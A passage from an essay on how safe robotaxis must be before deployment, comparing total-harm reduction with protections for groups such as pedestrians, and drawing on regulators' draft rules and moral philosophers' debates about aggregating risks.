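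Koopman uses the term "risk hot spots" for crashes that have something in common, such as a type of victim or a design flaw. In one example, Teslas using driver assistance crashed into emergency vehicles at least 14 times, injuring 15 people and killing one. US regulators already work largely by looking for such patterns. They order a recall when they can identify a specific fault, and have hardly ever acted against a car just because its overall crash rate was high.

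Koopman illustrates the gap this leaves with a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The cars have no particular defect to recall, but the roads could become much more dangerous because most human drivers are older and better. A regulator who looked only for defects would miss this, so Koopman still requires a lower total.

### Risk subsidy and safety standards

Koopman and Widen also describe how a computer driver can seem safe while making its own car less safe. Suppose older cars have 100 crashes over a certain distance. Newer ones with automatic emergency braking have 80 when a person drives them and 90 when the computer does. The manufacturer can truthfully say its self-driving cars crash 10 percent less than the average car, but the brakes account for all of the improvement, and the computer cancels out half of it. They call this a risk subsidy.

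A driver assistance feature may already have made its users more likely to crash, even though their cars did better than the national average. A 2023 analysis by Goodall estimated that early users of one such feature crashed 11 percent more often with it on than with it off, after adjustments. Their cars still did much better than the American fleet as a whole, where fewer cars had modern safety equipment.

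Someone who cares only about the total should also object to a risk subsidy, because keeping the brakes and leaving the computer off would result in the fewest crashes. The manufacturer's best reply is that some buyers would not have paid for a new car without the self-driving feature, so their alternative is their old car and its 100 crashes.

The demand that manufacturers follow safety standards is meant instead to give regulators some evidence before anyone has counted the deaths. At the US rate of about one road death per 74 million miles, even Waymo's 220 million miles would lead to only about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison. Without dictating a design, the standards require engineers to work out what could go wrong, including a fault that affects a whole fleet at once, and to show what they have done about it.

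Companies often complain that standards stifle innovation, and carmakers in the United States don't have to follow their industry's own standards. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the industry revised its standard for test drivers, but Koopman and Widen knew of no company still operating that publicly claimed to meet it. They base their argument on what other dangerous industries do and don't estimate how many deaths the standards would prevent, so this condition has less direct evidence than the others.

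### Thresholds instead of a single number

Koopman thinks it is a mistake to look for a single number that measures how safe a car is. He borrows the idea of satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed almost 80 years ago. Satisficing means setting a threshold for each thing that matters and accepting any option that meets them all, while optimizing means looking for the option with the best score on a single scale. For example, somebody locked in a room for several days needs enough air and enough water, and extra air does not make up for a lack of water.

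The invented city of riders and walkers shows how the two methods differ. In case C, a new car saves more people than either earlier car but still kills more walkers than human drivers do.

| | Riders killed | Walkers killed | Total | Fewer deaths than human driving? | Walkers no worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 80 | 20 | 100 | | |
| Case A | 48 | 12 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Case B | 30 | 30 | 60 | Yes | No |
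| Case C | 20 | 25 | 45 | Yes | No |

Someone who minimizes deaths is indifferent between A and B and prefers C to both. Someone who satisfices with these two thresholds accepts A and rejects B and C, even though 15 more people a year die in A than in C. She can still optimize among the cars that pass. Koopman and Widen similarly describe safety as an optimization problem with constraints.

An optimizer who worries about pedestrians could instead give their deaths more weight. If each pedestrian's death counts double, case C is still slightly better than case A, with 70 weighted deaths against 72. If it counts triple, A is better, with 84 against 95. Case B remains better than human driving until a pedestrian's death counts five times as much as a rider's. Koopman objects that nobody knows the right weights, and that any weights let one group's gains outweigh another group's safety. He asks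 whether a company that has prevented a passenger's death would then be allowed to run red lights.

But a threshold is also a strange kind of weighting. A car that killed 10 riders and 21 walkers would fail the threshold despite saving 69 lives a year, because it would kill one more walker than human drivers do. Koopman avoids this result by ruling out only a "substantive" increase in risk to a group. Somebody then has to decide how large an increase is substantive, and it would be odd to decide that without considering how many other lives the car would save.

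### What official standards require

Official bodies have mostly combined a lower total with protections for particular people. The term "positive risk balance" comes from an ethics commission that advised the German government in 2017. According to Koopman and Widen, the commission's second rule was that the authorities could not justify licensing automated cars without a positive risk balance. Under its third rule, risks that technology could not remove were acceptable if the balance was positive. The ninth rule ruled out setting one life against another in an unavoidable crash, so a car may not run over a bystander to save its occupants. But the commission left open whether a car might sometimes act to reduce the number of innocent people hurt.

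The ninth rule covers what a car does in a single crash, so it doesn't settle case B, where more pedestrians die without any car having chosen to hit one. A 2020 expert report to the European Commission addressed that case more directly. Its first recommendation was that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls, which would rule out B and C. Its fifth was that the cars should help reduce existing inequalities in risk.

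The binding rules are less clear on this point. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the regulations of the United Nations, the European Union, Germany and Britain. Under the UN and EU rules, a risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to passengers and other road users is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven" ordinary vehicle. This comparison is demanding because it excludes drunk and careless drivers, but a rule about overall risk might still allow case B.

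The review found a contradiction in German law. One clause prohibits self-driving vehicles from endangering anyone's life or health, while another prohibits them only from adding significant danger beyond what is normal in local traffic. Read literally, the stricter clause would ban every self-driving vehicle, since none is perfectly safe. A regulator who relies on thresholds has to set ones that real cars can meet, and Koopman agrees that the aim is not perfection.

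### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has gone further than most countries in writing several conditions for self-driving vehicles into law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport minister must draw up safety principles aimed at making the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the country's roads safer than they would be without them. The Act also requires a vehicle to travel "legally", which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules.

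A car can lower total road deaths without being as safe as a careful driver, or the reverse. Suppose that average drivers kill 10 people per billion miles and careful ones kill 6. A car that killed 8 would lower the total if it replaced average drivers, but it would be less safe than a careful driver. A car that killed 6 would match the careful driver but could still raise the total if people traveled twice as far.

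On June 17, the Department for Transport published a draft of the principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher, on the grounds that a stricter one would delay deployment, which is expected to save lives. It contains no numerical target because early fleets will be too small to measure whether they meet one. Officials will instead judge how the vehicles behave, for example whether they anticipate hazards and obey traffic law. The department believes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will make the roads safer overall. That is plausible, but a computer might behave well in every test and still fail in a way that no careful driver would.

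The sixth draft principle covers risk transfer. The department's commentary says that safer roads overall should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but the principle itself is weaker. It only requires vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group", and doesn't specify what the increase should be in proportion to. The car that killed 21 walkers instead of 20 would probably meet this requirement. In case B the walkers' risk rises by half, and a minister could argue that this is or isn't disproportionate.

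*Automated vehicles* (2026), the department's summary of responses, reports that 85 percent of the 59 respondents who answered a 2025 question about a principle on equality and fairness wanted one. Most participants were organizations with an interest in the subject, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Respondents disagreed more about how safe the cars should be. Some thought that matching careful drivers meant accepting today's deaths, while others warned that a higher standard would slow deployment and delay its benefits.

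None of this is in operation yet. Comments on the draft were due by September 9, 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the principles before the minister can authorize any vehicle under the Act. The government said it was aiming to have the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027 (Department for Transport, *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*). Britain opened a separate permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026, but nobody was using it in early September (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). London's first robotaxi service, which Wayve runs with Uber, uses cars with ordinary private hire licenses, so the law requires a human on board.

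### What the conditions cost

People who want to deploy as soon as total harm falls reply that more people die whenever a condition keeps off the road a car that would have lowered the total. Koopman and Widen acknowledged in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that legal and ethical constraints might reduce a system's benefits "or possibly even net safety". Koopman wrote in a footnote that acceptance will start with saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other conditions, and that the total can improve from there.

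The number of lives lost by imposing a condition depends on how hard it is to meet. Suppose the city refuses the car in case B until it kills no more pedestrians than human drivers do, and engineers achieve this in six months without making the car more dangerous for riders, which brings the total to 50 deaths a year. The city loses 20 lives by waiting and then saves 10 a year compared with case B, so it makes up the loss after two years of use. If the repair takes five years, the city loses 200 lives and needs 20 years of use to make up the loss.

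The city could do better by deploying the car at once and having the company fix it while it is in service. Over those six months, about five more walkers and 25 fewer riders would die than under human driving. The condition therefore saves lives overall only if the company, once it had permission to operate, would not have fixed the car or would have taken much longer. That is a real possibility, since only the riders are its customers. A permit that expired unless the walkers' death rate fell might give the company nearly as strong a reason to fix the car, with fewer deaths in the meantime.

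Limiting the number of robotaxis would still leave pedestrians worse off. If robotaxis took over half the trips, about 25 pedestrians a year would die instead of 20, because each robotaxi would still be just as dangerous to people on foot. Limiting them to highways, where hardly anyone walks, might let the city keep some of the gain for riders without putting pedestrians at greater risk.

Some extra requirements would cause few or no additional deaths in the long run. Defensive driving prevents crashes, and so does fixing a fault that keeps causing them. The conflict with saving lives is sharper when breaking a rule would make a car safer. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that cars which roll slowly through stop signs have fewer collisions overall because they avoid being rear-ended. They would still forbid it, and they tell manufacturers who dislike a traffic law to lobby for a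 change. If the study was right, people would die during the lobbying, but a company that could ignore any law it judged unsafe from its own data would be dangerous in other ways.

Meeting Koopman's condition about travel as a whole could also mean giving up things people value besides safety. A reader of his essay replied that if robotaxis let people make trips they could not make before, one has to weigh the added risk against what those trips are worth to them. The reader pointed out that strictly enforcing a 40-mile-an-hour limit on interstate highways would also reduce crashes, but few people would want it.

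Koopman defends the conditions on the grounds that they make the public more willing to accept the cars, which could save lives in the long run. In October 2023, a car run by the robotaxi company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. Cruise suspended its operations after the crash. One badly handled crash can harm a company out of proportion to its effect on the annual total. But this doesn't show that the public would turn against a car because of a small rise in walkers' deaths, which might be visible only in the statistics. If the public never noticed, and the car in case B could not be improved, refusing it would mean 40 more deaths a year. The city could then justify the refusal only by arguing that deploying the car would wrong the walkers.

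## Whether the person killed can object when the total falls

Deploying the car in case B wrongs the walkers only if they have a complaint that 40 fewer deaths a year does not outweigh. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about when one person's loss can outweigh gains to a larger number of people. They mostly use invented cases about drugs, vaccines and trapped swimmers, and some of their theories have surprising implications for the two cars.

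### Whether losses to different people add up

The best-known reply to Taurek is *Innumerate Ethics*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1978). Parfit called the patient who needs all of the drug David. If the choice were David's, he may keep the drug and let the other five die. Taurek thought that a stranger may do for David whatever David may do for himself, so a stranger has no duty to save the five either. He also denied that five deaths add up to a larger loss than one, because nobody suffers the total. Many people's minor headaches, he wrote, do not add up to anyone's having a migraine.

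Parfit answered that David may keep the drug because his own life is at stake, an excuse that a stranger who would lose nothing doesn't have. Perhaps a man may keep his arm rather than give it up to save someone's life. But a bystander who can save either the man's arm or the other person's life, without losing anything himself, should save the life. As for totals, one person can sensibly decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, even though he never feels all fifty at once. Parfit saw no reason for the headaches to stop adding up when fifty different people have one each.

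That leaves cases where adding up different people's harms seems wrong. Hardly anyone would let a woman die to spare a million people a headache. Parfit suggested that our reason in such cases may be that the person we help would otherwise be worst off. To test this, he asked whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind, rather than save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. The one person faces a much greater harm, but whichever choice we make, everyone we don't help would end up both blind and arthritic. Someone who would help the larger group here was probably never opposed to adding as such.

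People who add up benefits can take this concern into account. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025) works out how governments should regulate deadly risks if well-being is all that matters. He covers utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. A prioritarian might therefore give extra weight to the walkers' losses in case B because the walkers are poor, but she could still decide that enough gains to riders outweigh those losses.

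### Complaints one at a time

In the moral theory of the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon, different people's complaints cannot be added together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and whether an objection is reasonable depends on how it compares with the objections other individuals would have to the alternatives.

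Steuwer (2021) describes one of Scanlon's examples in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. After an accident in a television transmitter room, a worker is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about 15 minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his, so the station must cut the signal.

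The theory has a problem when the complaints are equal. Suppose the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has the same complaint against a principle that leaves them to drown, so it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Scanlon replies that one of the five could object to the coin. The lifeguard would also toss a coin if there were one swimmer on each rock, so tossing it now treats her as if she weren't there. He concludes that her claim breaks the tie and the lifeguard should save the five. The philosopher Michael Otsuka has criticized this argument, but many contractualists want to reach its conclusion.

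Parfit's later work suggests a harder case. Either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has a slightly stronger complaint than anyone else, but it is hard to believe that her extra day of pain matters more than nearly a hundred years of agony for each of a million people. Contractualists could treat the complaints as roughly equal and spare the larger group, but this would bring their view much closer to adding up losses across people.

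### Justifying a risk to everyone who runs it

Most policies change people's chances of harm without making it certain for anyone in particular, so a contractualist has to decide whether a person's complaint depends on her chances or on what later happens to her. The encyclopedia gives the example of Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life until a driver who has done nothing wrong hits and kills him while he is walking his dog. Bob's loss is far greater than the inconvenience any one person would suffer from living without cars. So if complaints depend on outcomes, nobody may drive, and the same reasoning would forbid almost every useful activity that carries a risk.

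Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, thought this problem defeated the whole approach. She concluded that many of the principles contractualists had proposed were really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would prohibit all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

The philosopher Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, tried to avoid this problem by judging policies ex ante, so that the strength of a person's complaint depends on how a policy changes that person's prospects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines.

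| | What happens to the children | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | All survive, each with one paralyzed leg | None |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child either recovers fully or dies | 0.1% for every child |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 recover fully and 1,000 die | 100% for 1,000 children whom doctors can already name |

Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead to about 1,000 deaths, but Frick thinks doctors may use vaccine 2 and not vaccine 3. He asks what they would choose for one child, Ann, if they cared about nobody else. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 then gives her 8 and vaccine 2 gives her an average of 9.99, so they should choose vaccine 2. The same is true for every other child. If Ann dies, the doctors can truthfully tell her parents that they made the best choice for her on the information they had. They cannot say this to the parents of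 the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 was certain not to protect.

Case A has the same structure as vaccine 2. Someone who cared only about one resident would choose robotaxis for her, because they cut her yearly risk to 0.6 in 10,000. The same is true of every other resident. The city can therefore justify the robotaxis to everyone, including the 60 people they go on to kill. It doesn't have to claim that 100 deaths are worse than 60, so even someone who agrees with Taurek about numbers could accept the robotaxis. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) defends a similar conclusion. He argues that it is fine to act in one individual's expected interests, and that many such acts can add up to a policy for a whole group.

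In a real city, a fall in the average risk does not show that everyone's risk has fallen. A sober driver who rarely goes out at night may have a risk of only 0.4 in 10,000, and that would rise to 0.6 if she had to switch to a robotaxi. Frick's argument works for her only if she is allowed to keep driving, or if she becomes safer when other people switch.

### What the walkers can say in case B

In case B the robotaxis are not in everyone's interest, so the city has to compare complaints. Robotaxis add 0.5 in 10,000 to a walker's yearly risk but take 0.625 in 10,000 off a rider's. Each rider therefore has a stronger complaint if the city keeps human drivers than any walker has if it deploys robotaxis. A contractualist who compares only changes in risk should favor deploying them, although walkers get nothing in return.

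The verdict changes if there are fewer walkers. Suppose that 950,000 residents ride and 50,000 walk. Human drivers kill 95 riders and 5 walkers a year, while robotaxis would kill 45 riders and 15 walkers. The total would still fall from 100 to 60. But each walker's annual risk would rise by 2 in 10,000, from 1 to 3, while each rider's would fall by about 0.53 in 10,000. A walker's complaint against robotaxis is therefore nearly four times as strong as a rider's complaint against keeping human drivers.

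It would stay that strong however many riders there were. With 95 million riders and the same 50,000 walkers, the car would save 5,000 riders a year and kill 10 more walkers, and Frick's theory on its own would still forbid using the car. Frick admits that his theory goes too far when following it would lead to many more deaths, and would let other principles override it in those cases. Rüger considers this ad hoc. He argues that if contractualists can appeal to the total number of deaths whenever their theory gives a bad answer, it is hard to see what the theory contributes.

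The encyclopedia's closest parallel to a walker is Jeb, an Amish farmer who has no use for modern life but lives under a flight path, where falling debris kills him. Planes exposed Jeb to a small risk and gave him no benefit. A contractualist might tell him that he has gained from living in a society where people can pursue their own goals, even if some of those goals put others at slight risk. A contractualist could say the same to the walkers, but the reply is weaker because their risk is much greater than the risk from falling aircraft parts. An extra risk of 0.5 in 10,000 a year comes to about 3 in 1,000 over 60 years.

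### The objection that somebody will certainly die

Frick's critics say his view gives too much importance to not knowing who will die. Rüger gives an example in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass, and the others are made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose between letting the villain shoot at Zeta, who will die, and letting him shoot at the other 25, who will survive but be disfigured by flying glass. Each of the 25 would drop from 10 to 9.5 on a scale where death is 0. Any contractualist would save Zeta.

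Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. For each hostage, letting the villain shoot at that box means a 1 in 26 chance of death and otherwise no harm, which averages 9.62. Sparing the person in the weak box averages 9.52, because nearly everyone ends up disfigured. Frick must therefore let the villain kill that person, although the only change is that you can't see into the boxes. Rüger thinks this trades one life for many small benefits, which is just what contractualists set out to avoid.

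Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, turn this kind of objection into a principle. They imagine two boys, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each. Another would give one boy perfect sight, worth 1, and leave the other with severely impaired sight, worth 0.65, with each boy equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine has the higher expected value for each boy, 0.825. But someone who cares about the worse-off boy would choose the first medicine if she knew that Bill would get the worse result, and also if she knew that Adam would. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should choose the first medicine now, because she already knows she would choose it with full information.

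Otsuka argues for a similar view in *Risking Life and Limb*. He says we should discount a complaint by the chance that *someone* suffers the harm, rather than by each person's own chance of suffering it. With vaccine 2, at least one child will almost certainly die, so the complaint against it has almost the full weight of a death. Someone who holds this view would accept a paralyzed leg for each of a million children to prevent about 1,000 deaths.

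People who judge by outcomes can accept both robotaxis, even though they struggle to permit ordinary driving. Bob's complaint was overwhelming because the alternative was inconvenience, but the alternative to the robotaxis is human driving, which also kills people. Somebody has a complaint about death whichever the city chooses, and if numbers break ties, 60 deaths are better than 100. This reasoning applies equally to case A and case B, whether the victims are riders or walkers. So on these figures the ex post view, which is supposed to be more protective, protects the walkers no more than adding up the deaths would.

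### Trouble on both sides

Judging by prospects can make an untested car easier to justify than a tested one. In Rüger's altered version of vaccine 3, doctors know that exactly 1,000 children carry a gene that makes the vaccine useless, but a computer failure has erased the names. As far as anyone can tell, each child's risk is now 0.1 percent, and the vaccine becomes permissible again. Likewise, suppose a fault kept robotaxis from recognizing an unusual type of wheelchair. Before testing, the company could honestly say that, as far as it knew, everyone's risk would fall. Once tests revealed the fault, it would have to justify the car to the people who use those wheelchairs. Frick allows decision-makers to remain ignorant only when finding out would cost more than they can reasonably be expected to spend, which would probably rule out skipping a cheap test.

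Steuwer tries to repair the view with three of Otsuka's cases. A comet carries a deadly germ, and the government can deal with it in a way that causes one known man in Florida to lose his leg or in one that endangers 40 million Californians.

- In the first case the danger is a dust that will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition.
- In the second a giant roulette wheel will pick one Californian at random.
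- In the third each Californian faces an independent 1 in 40 million chance of being shot, so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one dies.

Steuwer thinks the government should sacrifice the man's leg in the dust case, because the dust is already certain to kill a particular person, even if nobody knows who she is. With the roulette wheel, no particular person is certain to die yet, so Steuwer thinks everyone has only a tiny complaint and the government may endanger California. Otsuka would protect the Californians in both cases.

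Road crashes seem closer to the wheel and gun cases than to the dust case, because who gets hit depends on many things that happen after deployment. Steuwer's view should therefore permit case A. The unusual wheelchair case falls somewhere in between, because it is already settled which people the cars can't recognize, but most of them may never meet a robotaxi at a dangerous moment.

Outcome-based views have trouble with small changes in probability. Steuwer describes a coin toss that benefits one person and harms another whichever side comes up. An objector who cares only about guaranteed harm has to change her verdict once she learns that the coin might land on its edge and harm nobody. Otsuka's discounting removes this problem, since a tiny chance that nobody suffers makes only a tiny difference. Suikkanen instead proposes weighing both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they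 live under. Someone who holds this mixed view could object to case B because of the walkers' added risk while still counting the lives saved, but would need a way to weigh the two against each other.

### Whether identified people come first

Frick also used his theory to argue that a known person sometimes has priority over a larger number of unknown ones. A trapped miner will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent and saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the miner, since no single worker has a claim as strong as his. But if the money would protect 1,000 workers, saving about 20 lives, Frick agrees that the rescue would be a mistake.

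Rüger replied that this argument favors the miner because he has the strongest claim, not because anyone knows who he is. He also denied that people who judge by outcomes have to abandon the miner. He argued that a sensible person would take into account that the chance of at least two of the 100 workers dying for lack of the improvements is only about 60 percent.

*Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) collects chapters from several fields on why people are more willing to help identified victims, and whether they should be. Experiments can test whether people do favor identified victims, but whether they should is a moral question. Otsuka's chapter argues that not knowing who would suffer a larger harm is no reason to prevent a smaller one instead, even when there is no fact about who the victim would have been. Hare discusses whether people who don't give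 to charity can take comfort in the thought that nobody in particular is worse off as a result. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He thinks ex ante contractualism fits many people's intuitions about such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

Giving priority to identified people matters little in deciding whether to deploy a robotaxi, because at that point all the lives at stake are statistical. Withdrawing the car after a fatal crash is too late to help the victim, and the next victims are still statistical. Identity matters more when a company learns that its cars endanger a recognizable group, such as the wheelchair users. Even then, Frick's argument depends on how much risk they face, not on whether the company knows their names.

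Robotaxis also change the timing of traffic, so there may be no fact about who would have died without them. A bereaved family in case A can usually say that this particular crash would not have happened if a human had been driving, but often nobody can say what would have happened instead.

### Killing and failing to save

These comparisons give no special weight to killing. Many people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and this could change the result in case B. If imposing a risk counts more than 1.25 times as much as failing to remove an equal one, a walker's added risk of 0.5 in 10,000 outweighs the reduction of 0.625 in 10,000 that a rider would lose. For somebody who adds up deaths, a walker's death would have to count more than five times as much as a rider's to change the result. The idea that killing is worse therefore protects walkers much more if the city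 doesn't pool complaints.

The distinction is less helpful in case A. Human drivers kill people too, and each resident would rather face a 0.6 in 10,000 chance that a computer kills her than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person does. A regulator permits deadly driving whichever option it picks. The company might have a stronger reason than the regulator to hesitate, because if it stays out of the market, other people will do the killing.

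One way to oppose even case A is to combine a ban on killing with Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle. Suppose that human drivers would not have killed any of the people robotaxis would kill. With full information, the city would be choosing whether robotaxis kill 60 named people or human drivers kill 100 others. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill any 60 named people to save 100 others knows that she would refuse the robotaxis whatever the names were. By the principle, she should refuse them now, even though refusing raises every resident's risk. Hare's paper is partly an argument against moral constraints that lead to this kind of result. The result seems a good reason to reject either the ban or the principle, at least where everyone in the city would have asked for the robotaxis.

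The views divide over the two cars as follows.

| View | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the deaths | Deploy | Deploy |
| Compare each person's change in risk | Deploy | Deploy, since a rider gains more than a walker loses |
| The same, but imposing a risk counts at least 1.3 times as much as leaving one in place | Deploy | Refuse |
| Compare outcomes and let numbers break ties | Deploy | Deploy |
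| Never kill some people to save others, judged with full information | Refuse, if all the victims are new | Refuse, if all the victims are new |

The comparison between robotaxis and a surgeon who takes one patient's organs to save five is poor, partly because the surgeon needs that patient's body. The deaths of people killed by robotaxis do nothing to save the others. A closer comparison is turning a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one, which many people consider acceptable.

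Scanlon doubts that intentions explain the difference. He cites a version of the trolley case in which the side track loops back, so that the trolley will hit the five unless the one person's body stops it. Most people still think it permissible to turn the trolley, although saving the five now depends on hitting the one. Scanlon would instead ask which principles we could reasonably reject among those that permit others to take our lives. Hare has argued that a decent and rational person would kill one person, Amy, to save two others, Brian and Celia. According to the *Review of The Limits of Kindness* (2015), he reaches this conclusion through a long series of imagined worlds. Each is better for some people than the one before it and worse for nobody, though the people in it have changed very slightly. Most readers will probably be more confident that killing Amy is wrong than that every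 step in the series is sound.

### Germany's ruling on hijacked planes

In February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. The court held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would treat them as mere objects in an operation to save others, violating their dignity and their right to life. It rejected the argument by the law's supporters that the passengers would die soon anyway, saying that the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it is likely to last. The court raised no such objection to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board.

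Frick's view has difficulty explaining this ruling. Before anyone boards a plane, a law that lets pilots stop such attacks would probably make almost everyone safer, provided that the passengers would have died in any case. Yet the court forbade it, judging the law by what the state would be doing to the people on the plane when the pilot fired.

The encyclopedia describes a pair of cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm that show the same contrast. A city might let ambulances speed when this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. It might also forbid an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian when the delay would kill the five patients in the back. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, although both save five lives for each one lost. Some contractualists therefore judge general policies by people's prospects, but judge what a driver does to a particular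 pedestrian by the outcome.

Deploying a fleet of robotaxis is more like letting ambulances speed, while programming a car to run over a bystander to save its passengers is more like forbidding the driver to brake. The German ethics commission's ban on setting one life against another applies to that programming decision. The 2006 ruling therefore gives little support to a general ban on cars that will predictably kill some people, but it gives a strong reason for caution about what their software does after it detects a person in the road.

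### Applying the ideas to self-driving cars

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin answered Lin's worry about new victims much as Frick would. They argued that nobody knows beforehand whom the cars will kill or save, so a lower risk is in each road user's interest. This argument works for case A but not for a pedestrian in case B.

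The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He thought that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Under this test, a walker in case B might have to put up with robotaxis if the riders accepted comparable risks for her benefit, for instance from the ambulances and delivery vans she relies on. But the city would have to point to real advantages for her, and a fall in the total wouldn't be enough.

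In *Self-Driving Vehicles—an Ethical Overview* (2021), Hansson, Matts-Åke Belin and Björn Lundgren worried, like Kalra, that low tolerance for crashes could delay safer vehicles. They also pointed out that people might step in front of a self-driving car because they trust it to brake in time. If that happened often enough, pedestrian deaths could rise even though the cars drove better than human drivers.

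It is unclear whether those walkers would have a complaint. Scanlon discusses a city that has to move hazardous waste and warns residents to stay indoors. If a resident climbs the barriers out of curiosity and damages her lungs, Scanlon thinks the city has not wronged her, provided that it did enough to let people protect themselves. Much the same applies to an adult who jumps in front of a robotaxi to see it stop, but not to a six-year-old who has grown up watching the cars stop for everyone.

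## Who may decide to impose the risk

Even if nobody in case A has a good complaint about replacing human drivers with robotaxis, it doesn't follow that the robotaxi company may send its cars out. A dentist can be right that her neighbor needs a tooth pulled, but she may not pull it without his consent. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that someone who knows best is therefore in charge.

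People who care most about who decides can accept every figure in a company's safety report and still object to the company making the decision. They think the figures give someone with the proper authority a reason to approve deployment, but they deny that the company has that authority. They would also object to a government agency exceeding the powers its legislature gave it, however good its estimates were.

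The dentist's neighbor can be woken and asked, and if he refuses, the only harm is to his own tooth. A city can't require every resident's consent in this way, because if each of a million residents had a veto, a single refusal would leave everyone else in greater danger from human drivers. The position is more plausible if it demands only that the decision be made by a body accountable to the people at risk.

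### Why not leave it to the company

A robotaxi rider agrees to the ride when she orders it, and she can take the bus instead. A pedestrian can avoid robotaxis only by staying off the streets. The claim that she accepts the risk by continuing to walk around resembles an argument about obedience to governments that David Hume rejected in 1748. He wrote that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea.

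*Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) discusses whether people can trust autonomous vehicles and the companies behind them. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, said that as a pedestrian he would not accept a car that might decide to kill him after weighing up the other people in its path. He would join other pedestrians to ban such cars, whatever their benefits. His objection is narrower than refusing any car that might hit him by mistake, but it shows that overall benefits may count for little with someone who never agreed to be part of the calculation.

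The company also profits from its own estimate of the risk. Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that companies had significant incentives to cut corners at the expense of other road users. He asked whether people hoping for a windfall should decide for themselves what dangers are acceptable on public roads, and he doubted that lawsuits would always keep them careful. For example, if a safer design costs $50 million, and the company expects to pay $30 million to the families of people killed by the cheaper design, it saves $20 million by leaving the fault in.

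Widen, the law professor who wrote with Koopman on net risk, had studied a 2021 stock market filing by Aurora, a developer of self-driving vehicles. He complained that Aurora did not make clear in the filing how safe the vehicles would have to be before they ran without a safety driver. Aurora promised integrity in it, but also told staff to keep "the best interest of the company and our partners in mind". Widen worried that a company short of money would find it hard to judge its own readiness.

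Even perfectly honest companies could deploy a car that is more dangerous than human drivers. Suppose five companies each have a car that is slightly more dangerous, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its car is safer. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them deploys. Bostrom and two colleagues have called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. If an outside reviewer also had to agree, and missed a bad car 10 percent of the time, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. But the reviewer would also sometimes reject a car that is safer than human drivers.

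Some cities complain that other public bodies have taken the decision away from them. In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials. A Los Angeles Times editorial that month, *The robotaxi revolution is here* (2023), accepted that the technology might make driving safer but argued that cities should be able to regulate it, partly because empty robotaxis might circle the block and make traffic worse.

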